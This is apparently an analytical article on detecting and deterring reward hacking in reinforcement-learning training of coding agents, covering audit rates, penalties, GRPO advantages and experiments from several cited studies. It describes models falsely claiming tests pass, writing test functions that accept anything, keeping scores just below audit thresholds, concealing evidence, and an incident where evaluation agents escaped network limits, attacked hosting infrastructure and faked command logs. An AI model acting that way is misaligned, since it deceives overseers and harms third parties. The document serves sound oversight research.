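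The drawback is that the agent may give up too soon. Suppose it would solve a task with probability q if it kept working. Giving up at once earns h, while working on and then reporting honestly earns q + (1 − q)h on average, which is q(1 − h) more. Raising h from 0 to 0.5 halves both the checking needed and this reward for effort. Raising the penalty instead also reduces the checking needed, but leaves the reward for effort unchanged, provided the agent knows whether it has succeeded.

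In this calculation, continuing to work still earns more than giving up, but time limits can reverse the result. Suppose that 20 percent of long attempts succeed, 50 percent end in an honest report of failure, and 30 percent run out of time and earn 0. If an honest report of failure earns h = 0.5, a long attempt earns 0.45 on average, while giving up at once earns 0.5. If all eight rollouts in a group give up, they earn the same reward, so GRPO has no signal to correct the habit. A developer might avoid this by giving h only when no other rollout in the group has solved the task, but would then need to check for lying more often in groups where one had.

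*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows how far such a habit can go. The researchers trained small models against a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. One reward model, built on Llama 3.2, favoured displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look up an answer. Training against it raised the share of factual questions that a Qwen model left unanswered from 10 to 67 percent and cut its share of correct answers from 41 to 21 percent. For a Llama model, the unanswered share rose from 21 to 98 percent and the correct share fell from 35 to 2 percent. The experiment had no explicit reward for declining to answer, so it doesn't indicate what value of h would be safe for coding agents.

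### False alarms

Let f be the false-alarm rate, the probability that the check wrongly rejects a true claim. A true claim then earns 1 − f(1 + L) on average. The table uses the earlier example of a 480-test suite in which each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at random.

| Penalty L | 20 tests (f = 2%) | Full rerun (f = 38%) | Full rerun, three failures in a row required |
|---|---|---|---|
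| 0 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.80 | −2.81 | 1.00 |

If the penalty is 9 and the full suite is rerun only once, an agent whose code is correct loses 2.81 on average by reporting that it is correct. It would do better to report a failure that didn't happen, and training would push it to do so.

A truthful claim earns more than a report of failure only if f is below (1 − h)/(1 + L), the same threshold that d must exceed. The developer must therefore set L and h so that this threshold falls between the false-alarm rate f and the detection probability d. If f is as high as d, no choice works, and auditing fewer rollouts doesn't help because it lowers both in the same proportion. The difference d − f is J, which Rad and colleagues use to predict whether wrong answers disappear during training.

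Rerunning a failed test before penalizing the agent lowers f much more than d. If the random failures are independent, requiring a test to fail three times in a row reduces the full rerun's false-alarm rate from 38 percent to less than one in a million.

Repetition works less well for very unreliable tests. A test that fails 30 percent of the time fails three times in a row 2.7 percent of the time. If the test was already unreliable, an honest agent loses an average of 0.27 per claim when the penalty is 9. If the agent's own change made the test unreliable, the 2.7 percent chance of a penalty is well below the 10 percent needed to deter the agent. The checker should therefore compare repeated runs on the old and new code before applying the penalty.

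False alarms also use up reviewers' time if a person has to confirm each accusation. Suppose agents make 1,000 claims, of which 20 are false, and the check catches 50 percent of false claims but also flags 2 percent of true ones. It flags about 10 false claims and 20 true ones, so two-thirds of the reviews concern honest agents. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) studies regulators who use AI to find violations by companies. It concludes that when human reviewers are scarce, the false-positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection, and that partial investment in monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence.

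### Certainty and severity

If false alarms are rare, a heavy penalty seems to reduce the amount of testing needed. With h = 0, a false claim earns nothing on average whether the checker catches half of such claims at a penalty of 1 or a tenth at a penalty of 9. If the checker uses full reruns, catching a tenth takes one fifth as much testing as catching half.

Becker (1974) made this argument about criminal law in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968. He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to benefit more from it than from their other options. Catching offenders requires spending on police and courts, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. If offenders care only about the average outcome, the state can therefore save money by making convictions very rare and fines very large.

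For people who dislike risk, raising the punishment by a given percentage deters more than raising the probability of conviction by the same percentage, which strengthens the case for rare, severe punishment. The probability matters more for people who like risk. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. For offenders who like risk, the cheapest policy generally combines a moderate probability with a moderate punishment.

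GRPO weakens large penalties because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. This undercuts Becker's argument, which would otherwise seem to favour rare, severe audits because a training method that follows the average reward is risk-neutral. Suppose six of eight rollouts falsely claim success and two honestly report failure. An uncaught lie earns 1, a caught lie earns −L = −9, and an honest report earns h = 0. If the check catches none of the six, the standard deviation is 0.43, and the division increases the advantage of lying over honest reporting from 1 to 2.3. If it catches one, the standard deviation is 3.2, and the division shrinks the average disadvantage of lying from 0.67 to 0.21.

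On average over the possible numbers of caught claims, training in this group favours lying until the detection probability reaches about 25 percent, rather than 10 percent. With a penalty of 1, the threshold stays at 50 percent. The division acts much like a taste for risk in Becker's model, since in both cases more certain detection deters lying more than a larger penalty does. The exact figure depends on the mix of reports in the group. Developers can leave out the division, but a rare large penalty can then dominate a training update.

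### Why the inspector randomizes

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and an inspectee who may break the rules. In its simplest form, the inspector decides whether to audit and the inspectee decides whether to cheat. If the inspectee can predict the audits, they will cheat whenever none is due, so the inspector has to choose at random.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) applies this to AI, describing a scheduler that chooses the checks that detect the most for the resources they use, then randomizes which claims they cover. If those checks always covered the same claims, an agent that games the system could predict the audit, making it equivalent to no audit.

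The timing of the random draw matters too. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes a system in which one model answers or abstains, a second model can flag the answer, and an expensive judge reviews some cases. The system selects cases for random review only after both models' decisions are fixed. The second model therefore can't rely on silence to protect a wrong answer, because a random review may expose the error and lead to penalties for both models.

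Random audits don't eliminate cheating if the developer decides each time whether an audit is worth the effort. Suppose an audit takes 10 minutes of machine time and the developer values exposing a false claim at 200 minutes. Auditing is then worthwhile only if more than 5 percent of claims are false. If agents lie less often than that, the developer stops auditing and lying becomes worthwhile again. At equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy, 5 percent of claims are false.

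The inspector can do better by committing to an audit rate in advance, which Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir call "leadership" in *Inspection games* (2002). At a rate just above the threshold, honesty is always the better choice. The audits then find nothing and seem wasteful, but cutting them would make lying the better choice again. A training system can commit easily, since a program can keep the rate fixed. Telling a model about a review reduced cheating in Ghosh's experiments, but the system must also audit at the rate it announces, because an agent in training can learn the actual rate from its rewards.

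### Agents that can hide the evidence

These calculations treat the detection probability as the checker's choice, but an agent may be able to lower it by tampering with the evidence. Gans and Holden model an agent that decides both whether to break the rules and how much effort to put into concealment. They find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions:

- The evidence of a violation survives attempts to conceal it.
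- The agent cannot learn before it acts whether an audit will take place.
- The penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward.

Stronger auditing deters some agents but gives the remaining violators more reason to hide what they do. The share of violators caught can therefore fall as auditing increases, so a low catch rate is poor evidence of good behaviour. If an agent gains more by cheating than it loses by erasing the evidence, no audit rate or penalty deters every type of agent. The developer then has to protect the evidence, make concealment harder or reduce the gain from cheating, for example by giving credit for stopping.

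Rare audits with severe penalties are especially vulnerable if the agent can find out about them in advance. In the simple model above, suppose the agent can learn whether the checker will audit its rollout, but doing so lowers its payoff by k. It then lies only when there is no audit. Before subtracting k, it gains an average of (1 − a)(1 − h) over always being honest, where a is the audit rate and the audit is perfect. This strategy is unprofitable only if the audit rate is above 1 − k/(1 − h). With h = 0 and k = 0.2, the rate must be above 80 percent, however large the penalty. This is a simple case of Gans and Holden's result that such an agent creates a minimum audit rate that no penalty can lower. Choosing at random whether to audit after the rollout ends removes this minimum, because the agent has nothing to learn in advance.

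The claim that all tests pass is easier to protect than claims about what the agent did, because the evidence for it is the submitted code rather than a log.

Gans and Holden apply their theory to an incident in July 2026. Agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to exploit particular weaknesses and submit the secret strings they found. Many had already obtained the strings by unauthorized means but kept attacking other systems, because they expected a check on how they got the strings and wanted to defeat it. OpenAI's grader didn't check this. Some agents developed ways to make a record of commands show actions they hadn't taken.

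The agents expected to be disqualified, but that would lose them at most the credit for the task, and stopping would have earned them nothing. This corresponds to L = 0 and h = 0, where a false claim never does worse than an honest report. Agents that believed they were already disqualified had nothing more to lose. This explanation fits the incident well, but Gans and Holden chose the case after the fact, so it isn't an independent test of their theory.

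### An experiment on audit rates and fines

The training experiment by Wang and colleagues tests whether more certain or more severe penalties work better. It audits a learned reward model rather than a test suite, so its percentages do not translate directly into how often to rerun tests. A small reward model supplied the everyday reward, and the audit used the average score of two much larger models as the measure of true quality. The small model could therefore overrate an answer by any amount, whereas a claim that all tests pass is either true or false.

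In the audit experiments, Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters for 600 steps, with 512 answers per step. Each answer received the small model's score unless it was audited, in which case it received the larger models' score. If the audit showed that the small model had overrated the answer by more than a set tolerance, a penalty of F times the excess was subtracted. They varied the audit probability p but kept p × F equal to 1, so the expected penalty for a given excess stayed the same.

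The audits brought the larger models' scores into training, so those scores could no longer measure the result neutrally. Instead, two other language models compared the trained model's answers to 300 prompts with its answers before reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of comparisons the trained model won. The last column gives the share of the small model's score gain that the larger models' score did not support.

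| Audits | Fine F | Comparisons won | Unsupported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% | 41% |
| Random 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| Random 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| Random 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| Random 5% | None | 68.0% | 37% |
| Targeted, 8.2% on average | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |
| All answers | None | 75.7% | Below 0 |

Frequent, mild audits did better than rare, severe ones when the expected fine was held constant. The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the audit probability (95 percent interval 1.6 to 6.5). Rare, severe audits halved the unsupported gain but barely improved the answers.

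Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to unstable training. Their method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a few large penalties could dominate an update. The most negative training signal was −28.7 at a 2 percent audit rate, −7.5 at 20 percent, and −1.3 without audits.

More frequent audits also gave the model more accurate scores to learn from, which could have improved it even without deterrence. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran 5 percent audits without fines. These raised the win rate by 1.4 points, compared with 4.3 points with fines, so deterrence probably explains most of the gain at that rate. They did not run the same control at 20 percent, where the extra information would matter more.

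The comparison also holds the expected fine constant, but not the time spent on audits. A 20 percent rate means about 102 audits per step, ten times as many as a 2 percent rate. If each audit ran a 10-minute test suite, auditing would take 17 machine-hours per step instead of 1.7. Most of the improvement came between 2 and 5 percent, and going from 5 to 20 percent added only half a point for four times as many audits. With only three training runs at each rate, the best rate remains uncertain, but the results give little support to very rare audits with huge penalties.

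### Random and targeted audits

The targeted audits checked every answer that the everyday reward model scored much higher than a reward model from another family did. Wang and colleagues set the threshold for this gap to select 5 percent of answers before reinforcement learning. As training changed the model, the two reward models disagreed more often, and the targeted audit rate rose to 8.2 percent, while the random audit rate stayed fixed.

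Targeted audits had the highest win rate of any partial auditing method, but mostly because there were more of them. Random audits at the 5 percent rate raised the win rate by 0.28 percentage points per thousand audits, and targeted audits raised it by 0.26. Targeting's 2.3-point lead over random 5 percent audits could also be due to chance, since the 95 percent interval runs from −1.0 to 5.3.

A fixed threshold can also teach the model to keep its disagreement scores just below it. Economists see similar behavior in tax data, where people report incomes just below the point at which a higher rate begins. Wang and colleagues looked for this bunching in the disagreement scores. They found 3.7 percent more answers just below the audit threshold than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1 percent under random audits. The interval for the difference, −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points, includes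 zero, so this is only tentative evidence of evasion. The overall audit rate rose during training, so the model wasn't escaping audits on a large scale.

A coding agent might more easily avoid a threshold based on something simple, such as the number of lines changed. It has less control over how many rollouts in its group pass. With either kind of threshold, giving every rollout some chance of a random audit keeps the detection probability above zero just below the threshold, and the penalty can be set for that lower probability.

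## Using a few full reruns to correct the training update

The thresholds for deterring false claims assume that each report is treated separately and that training favours whatever gets more reward on average. But GRPO compares rollouts of the same task with each other, so the same audit result can reverse the training signal in one group and change nothing in another. A developer who can do only a few full reruns has to decide which rollouts to audit and what reward to give a false pass, which is a rollout that passes the weak check but fails the full one.

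### How GRPO turns rewards into advantages

The technical name for GRPO's training signal is the advantage. In a group of K rollouts with mean reward r̄, a rollout with reward r_i has the advantage

A_i = r_i − r̄.

Many training systems also divide this by the group's standard deviation. The update then moves the model's parameters in the direction

A_1 ∇log π(y_1) + … + A_K ∇log π(y_K),

where π(y_i) is the probability that the model gives to rollout y_i, and ∇log π(y_i) is the direction that raises it fastest. A rollout with an advantage of zero therefore contributes nothing. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that GRPO and related algorithms learn from recently generated samples and do not keep a store of old scores. A full rerun therefore has to finish before the update that it is meant to correct.

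Suppose a group of four rollouts contains one false pass and three failures. Passing the weak check earns a reward of 1 and failing it earns 0, so the average reward is 0.25. The table shows the effect of auditing the false pass.

| Reward of the false pass | Its advantage | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no audit) | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.75 | +0.25 |

Resetting the failed patch's reward to 0 makes all four rewards equal, so the group has no effect on training. The model doesn't learn the shortcut from this update, but it doesn't learn to avoid it either. A reward of −1 trains the model to avoid the shortcut.

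The result is different if the other three rollouts are correct. Without an audit, all four get a reward of 1 and an advantage of zero, so the update doesn't reinforce the false pass. Resetting the false pass's reward to 0 gives it an advantage of −0.75 and each correct rollout +0.25. The plain reset is enough in this group because the correct rollouts keep the mean reward above 0.

### The reflected penalty

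Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, generalize the reward of −1. If a rollout earns *a* for passing the weak check and *b* for failing it, a caught false pass receives 2*b* − *a*. They call this the reflected penalty because it is as far below the failure reward as the pass reward is above it. They prove that if every pass in a group is false, every other rollout earns *b*, and the full check covers all the passes, the penalty flips the sign of every advantage in the group without changing its size.

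A reward between b and a would be too weak a correction. In the group of four, cutting the false pass's reward from 1 to 0.5 still leaves it with an advantage of +0.375, so training still reinforces it.

When the group also contains correct rollouts, the reversal is no longer exact, but the corrected advantages still favor the correct rollouts and penalize the false pass. With one correct rollout, one false pass and two failures, both passes start with an advantage of +0.5. After the audit, the correct rollout has +1, the false pass −1 and the failures 0.

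The size of the penalty matters less if the training system divides by the standard deviation. In the original group of four, the false pass then has an advantage of +1.5 before the audit and −1.5 after it, whether the penalty is −1 or −100, because a larger penalty also raises the standard deviation. (These figures divide by K − 1 when computing the standard deviation, as Li and colleagues do.)

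### Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first

An uncaught false pass gets the largest advantage when few other rollouts in its group pass. The table shows the advantage of each pass in a group of 16, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

| Passes in the group | Advantage | Advantage divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.94 | +3.75 |
| 4 | +0.75 | +1.68 |
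| 8 | +0.50 | +0.97 |
| 12 | +0.25 | +0.56 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

If the passes are equally likely to be false, a full rerun is therefore worth most in a group with a single pass. Li and colleagues build their method on this:

1. Run the weak check on every rollout in the training step and count the passes in each group.
2. Set the budget as a fraction p of all the passes.
3. Sort the groups that have at least one pass, starting with the fewest and breaking ties at random.
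4. Run the full check on every pass in each group, in that order, until the next group no longer fits the budget.
5. Audit that next group with a probability equal to the remaining budget divided by its number of passes.
6. Give each caught false pass the reward 2b − a and compute the advantages.

For example, five groups might have 1, 2, 4, 6 and 12 passes, 25 in total. A budget of 40 percent allows 10 full reruns. The three smallest groups use seven of them. The group with six passes needs more than the remaining three, so the system audits it with a probability of one half. On average, this uses 10 reruns.

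Li and colleagues prove that this order is the best possible under certain conditions. They define J by adding up the advantages of the false passes in each group, dividing by the group's size, and summing over all groups. If J is positive, training reinforces false passes on balance, so a good audit makes J as negative as possible. Let d_k be the average drop in J from auditing a whole group with k passes, divided by the k reruns it takes. If d_k is never negative and never rises with k, auditing the groups with the fewest passes first gives the lowest expected J.

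The proof treats allocating the rerun budget as a knapsack problem. Each rerun in a group with k passes lowers J by d_k on average, so the system should use its reruns on the groups with the highest d_k. The result covers only methods that audit whole groups, select them by number of passes and chance alone, and give every caught false pass the same reward. It also assumes that the mix of correct and false passes in a group depends only on the number of passes. The theorem doesn't cover methods that read the patches, perhaps with a dependency map or a risk score, and these might do better.

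Whether d_k falls as k rises depends on which groups contain the false passes. Li and colleagues give a formula for the simple case in which the passes in a group are either all correct or all false. With 16 rollouts per group and division by the standard deviation, a group with one pass is a better use of a rerun than a group with eight if the single pass is at least 26 percent as likely to be false as the eight are. This requirement is lenient, but a project could fail it if single passes were usually correct solutions to hard tasks and shortcuts occurred mostly on easy tasks.

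The condition roughly held in the experiments. Li and colleagues tested the rule on 72 combinations of saved rollouts and audit settings and scored each in two ways, giving 144 cases. Auditing the fewest passes first was the best method of its class in 123 cases and nearly matched the best method in the other 21.

### Scaling up the correction from a random audit

Random audits can aim at the same result by making each correction larger. The standard technique is inverse-probability weighting, which divides a measured quantity by the probability of measuring it. If the full check covers each pass with probability p, and c is the reward that a false pass would receive under a full audit, a caught false pass receives

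a + (c − a)/p.

Its average reward is then (1 − p)a + p(a + (c − a)/p) = c, the same as under a full audit, so the correction is unbiased.

In the group of four, suppose p is 25 percent and c is −1. A caught false pass then receives 1 − 2/0.25, or −7. Three times in four, the false pass isn't audited and its advantage is +0.75. When it is audited, its advantage is −5.25. The average is −0.75, the same as with a full audit.

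Dividing by the standard deviation breaks this correction. Without an audit, the false pass has an advantage of +1.5. With an audit, the reward of −7 raises the standard deviation from 0.5 to 3.5, so the advantage is only −1.5. The average advantage is +0.75, so training reinforces the false pass even though its average reward is −1. A larger correction can't help, because no advantage in a group of K rollouts can fall below −(K − 1)/√K, or −1.5 for a group of four.

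The large correction can also leave uncaught false passes with a higher advantage than failures. In an example from Li and colleagues, a group of eight has four false passes and four failures, and the audit catches one false pass and gives it an advantage of −5.94. The three uncaught false passes then have an advantage of +0.59 each, while the failures have +0.17.

Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (2026), in the blog post *Audit the group, not the patch*, avoid the problem by correcting the advantages after the division. As Li and colleagues describe the method, the system audits a whole group with probability q. In an audit, it computes the group's advantages from both the weak check and the full check, subtracts the weak-check advantages from the full-check ones, divides the difference by q, and adds the result to the weak-check advantages. In the group of four with q at 25 percent, an audit changes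 the false pass's advantage from +1.5 to 1.5 − 3/0.25, or −10.5. Averaged over many groups, audited or not, the advantage is −1.5, which again matches a full audit.

This work is unusually close to the problem of checking coding agents, because it uses recorded software-engineering attempts to estimate the training signal that the full test suite would give. But Sakib and colleagues trained no model on the corrected signal. They measured how much the estimates varied, and to reduce this variation they favoured groups with more passes, the reverse of the order that Li and colleagues recommend. The two recommendations have different aims, since estimating the full-audit signal accurately is not necessarily the way to discourage false passes with the least testing.

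### LeetCode problems with a replaceable test function

Li and colleagues tested their method in two environments from earlier research. In the LeetCode environment, the model writes a program for a contest-style problem, and the weak check runs either the problem's tests or a test function that the model includes in its answer. This means a model can pass by writing a test function that accepts anything. The full check runs the problem's real tests.

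They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, by adjusting a small set of added parameters. Each step had 16 problems with 16 rollouts each, and the system divided by the standard deviation. Every run lasted 40 steps and started from the same checkpoint, at which 24 percent of rollouts were false passes. A pass earned 3.5 and a failure 0.5, so the reflected penalty was −2.5. The table gives the share of false passes in the last ten steps, as a range where there were several runs.

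| Share of passes audited | Reward for a caught false pass | Runs | False passes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None caught | 1 | 53.4% |
| All | 0.5 | 3 | 1.4–21.1% |
| All | −2.5 | 3 | 0% |
| 33%, single passes at random | −2.5 | 3 | 45.6–55.8% |
| 33%, whole groups in random order | −2.5 | 3 | 36.3–51.7% |
| 33%, fewest passes first | −2.5 | 3 | 0–0.2% |
| 20%, fewest passes first | −2.5 | 2 | 0.1–0.3% |
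| 10%, fewest passes first | −2.5 | 2 | 40.2–45.0% |

The outcome depended on the order in which the system audited the groups. When it started with the groups that had the fewest passes, false passes nearly disappeared within about ten steps. This order also required about half as many full checks as random order, because the budget is a fraction of all passes and there were fewer passes once the false ones had gone. During the first five steps, 55 to 63 percent of the audits caught a false pass, compared with 44 to 46 percent in random order.

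The model wrote about the same share of correct programs with either audit order, both in training and on new problems, so starting with the fewest passes mostly turned false passes into plain failures. This is still a large gain for a developer who wants accurate results. On new problems, false passes made up 49 to 62 percent of answers after random-order audits and at most 0.3 percent after audits that started with the fewest passes.

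Catching every false pass with full audits didn't fully stop the model from defining its own tests when a caught false pass earned the same reward as a failure. One reason is that a correct program can include its own test function and still pass the full check, so it earns the full reward and reinforces the habit. In one of these runs, 43 percent of answers at the end still defined their own tests. With the reflected penalty, at most 0.12 percent did.

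The penalty also mattered for partial audits. In single runs that audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, resetting the reward to 0.5 left 46.4 percent false passes, no better than auditing eight random groups. The reflected penalty reduced this to 0.04 percent.

At a budget of 10 percent, the audits reached too few groups to offset the reinforcement in the others. This fits the condition given by Moya and colleagues that their correction works only if it outweighs the pressure toward accepted errors. With a penalty of −11.5, false passes fell to about 2 percent, but rose to 10 percent by the end of the run and to 45 percent within ten further steps. Multiplying the change in the audited groups' advantages by 3.1, after the division by the standard deviation, left 0.04 percent false passes in a single run at this budget.

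### Countdown-Code and the cost of noisy corrections

In Countdown-Code, the model combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that should equal a target. It writes both the expression and the target into a solution file, so it can pass the weak check by replacing the target with its expression's value. The full check compares the answer with the original numbers and target.

Li and colleagues trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-3B, using 32 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. The runs again lasted 40 steps and started with about 25 percent false passes. The audit budget was 28 percent of passes, and the reflected penalty was −0.8. Auditing whole groups in random order with this penalty failed again, leaving 50 percent false passes in the one run they tried.

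All the methods in the next table reduced false passes to 2.2 percent or less, but they differ in how well the model solved 1,000 new problems afterwards. Each method had three runs, and the last column gives the number of full checks in one run.

| Method | Accuracy compared with fewest passes first | Full checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest passes first | | 1,403 |
| Inverse-probability weighting, without dividing by the standard deviation | 6.1 to 11.8 points lower | 1,341 |
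| Correcting the advantages of random groups | 8.0 to 11.5 points lower | 1,429 |
| Auditing every pass | From 2.2 points lower to 2.1 higher | 5,089 |

The two random methods estimate the update that a full audit would give. Since the full audit did well, their lower accuracy must come from noise in the estimates or from the way they spread the audits. In any one step, they leave most groups uncorrected and give a few a very large correction. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first never corrects the groups it doesn't reach, but its updates are much less noisy. Here it matched the full audit with 28 percent of the checks.

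Unfinished answers explain little of the difference. The random methods sometimes taught the model to write until it hit the length limit. Li and colleagues let the model continue 1,779 of these cut-off answers from the weighting runs, up to twice the limit, and only nine turned out correct.

Li and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by correcting the advantages with a higher audit probability for groups with fewer passes. In the single run, accuracy rose by 6.8 points and came within 1.2 points of their own method. But to choose the probabilities, they had first run the full check on 5,250 passes, which they did not count in the budget. Together with the 1,498 checks during training, that is more checks than a full audit took.

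In LeetCode, correcting the advantages of random groups did about as well as starting with the groups that had the fewest passes. Random selection left 3.4 percent false passes in one of three runs and nearly eliminated them in the other two. It caused no detectable loss of accuracy, but accuracy barely changed under any method in LeetCode, so this is weak evidence that noise is harmless there.

As expected, dividing by the standard deviation hurt inverse-probability weighting, which in single runs left 19 percent false passes with the division and 0.8 percent without it. The low-pass-first method worked with or without the division. Without it, the method solved more training problems, by 4 to 11 points, but produced longer answers.

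### Why random audits failed with a fixed penalty

Li and colleagues' results for random audits seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who found random and targeted audits about equally efficient per audit. Differences in the penalties explain most of this conflict. Wang and colleagues increased the penalty as audits became rarer, whereas Li and colleagues kept the reflected penalty fixed in their random-order runs.

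With a fixed reflected penalty and random audits, the average reward of a false pass is

(1 − p)a + p(2b − a) = a − 2p(a − b).

This is below the failure reward b only if p is above one half. In LeetCode, with a third of the passes audited, a false pass still earned about 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for a failure. The random audits were therefore too rare for their penalty to deter false passes, as the deterrence threshold from the previous section predicts for a penalty of 1 with no reward for honesty.

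When the system audits a whole group whose passes are all false, dividing by the standard deviation leaves a large penalty with no more effect than a small one. A larger penalty therefore doesn't lower that threshold as it normally would, and random group audits discourage false passes in such groups only if they cover more than half of those groups. Li and colleagues audited 40 percent of LeetCode groups at random with a penalty of −11.5, and false passes persisted in both runs. Wang and colleagues did not divide by the standard deviation, so their larger penalties kept their effect.

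The two studies also chose different answers to audit. Wang and colleagues picked answers on which two reward models disagreed. Disagreement can reveal a suspicious answer, but it doesn't measure how strongly the answer's group reinforces it. The other study started with the groups that had the fewest passes, which targets that reinforcement directly.

Random selection can work if the correction grows as audits become rarer and the training system applies it so that the division does not cancel it. Both methods that did this in Countdown-Code suppressed false passes but also reduced accuracy.

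### Predicting whether an audit plan will work

Li and colleagues also used J to predict the outcome of training. They applied an audit plan to rollouts from the starting checkpoint and checked the sign of J. A negative J predicted that false passes would end below 2 percent, and a positive J predicted 10 percent or more. These predictions were right for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 whose predictions were recorded beforehand. They did not compare J with a simpler predictor.

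The size of J predicted training results poorly. A more elaborate method, which audited only part of each group, had a more negative J than the low-pass-first method but ended with more false passes, 48 percent compared with 31 percent. Both methods started from step 120 and audited 20 percent of passes. When the low-pass-first method started from step 80 with the same budget, it almost eliminated false passes. Starting audits before a shortcut has spread probably helps, although the evidence is one pair of runs.

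As a shortcut spreads, it can also become harder for the audits to catch. In the LeetCode runs where a caught false pass earned the failure reward, the share of false passes found in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80 percent. By then, the groups with the fewest passes held no more false passes than random groups.

### Applying the method to slow test suites

Li and colleagues tested models of 3 and 4 billion parameters for 40 steps, using two full checks that were both quick to run and reliable. A project's full test suite may be slow or unreliable, so the savings for a coding agent are still a projection. Suppose a training step has 512 rollouts, half of them pass the weak check, and the full suite takes 10 minutes. Only the 256 passes need an audit, because a rollout that failed some of the tests can't pass them all. Auditing every pass would take about 43 machine-hours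 per step, and auditing 28 percent of them would take about 12.

The method may still slow training down. The system can't sort the groups until the last rollout of the step has finished, so the full reruns start only then. Even with a machine for each of the 72 reruns, every step takes 10 minutes longer. Random audits, by contrast, can start as soon as a rollout or group finishes. Auditing every group that has, for example, three or fewer passes would avoid most of the wait, but the number of reruns would vary from step to step.

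False alarms are a more serious problem, because the method concentrates audits on the rollouts where a mistake does the most damage. If one rollout in a group of 16 solves a hard task, its advantage is +3.75 after division by the standard deviation. If a flaky test fails during the audit, the reflected penalty changes the advantage to −3.75, and the model learns to avoid the only correct solution it found. Repeating failed tests before applying the penalty matters even more here than with random audits.

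Low-pass-first audits also can't replace the random audits that show how common false passes are, since they look mainly where few rollouts pass.

Full reruns can't correct the training update for a fault that every rollout in a group shares. If all eight rollouts in a group pass the weak check and break the same unchecked test, a full audit gives them all the same penalty, so their rewards stay equal and every advantage is zero. The developer can see the fault from the audit, but GRPO can train the model to avoid it only once at least one rollout in a group avoids it.
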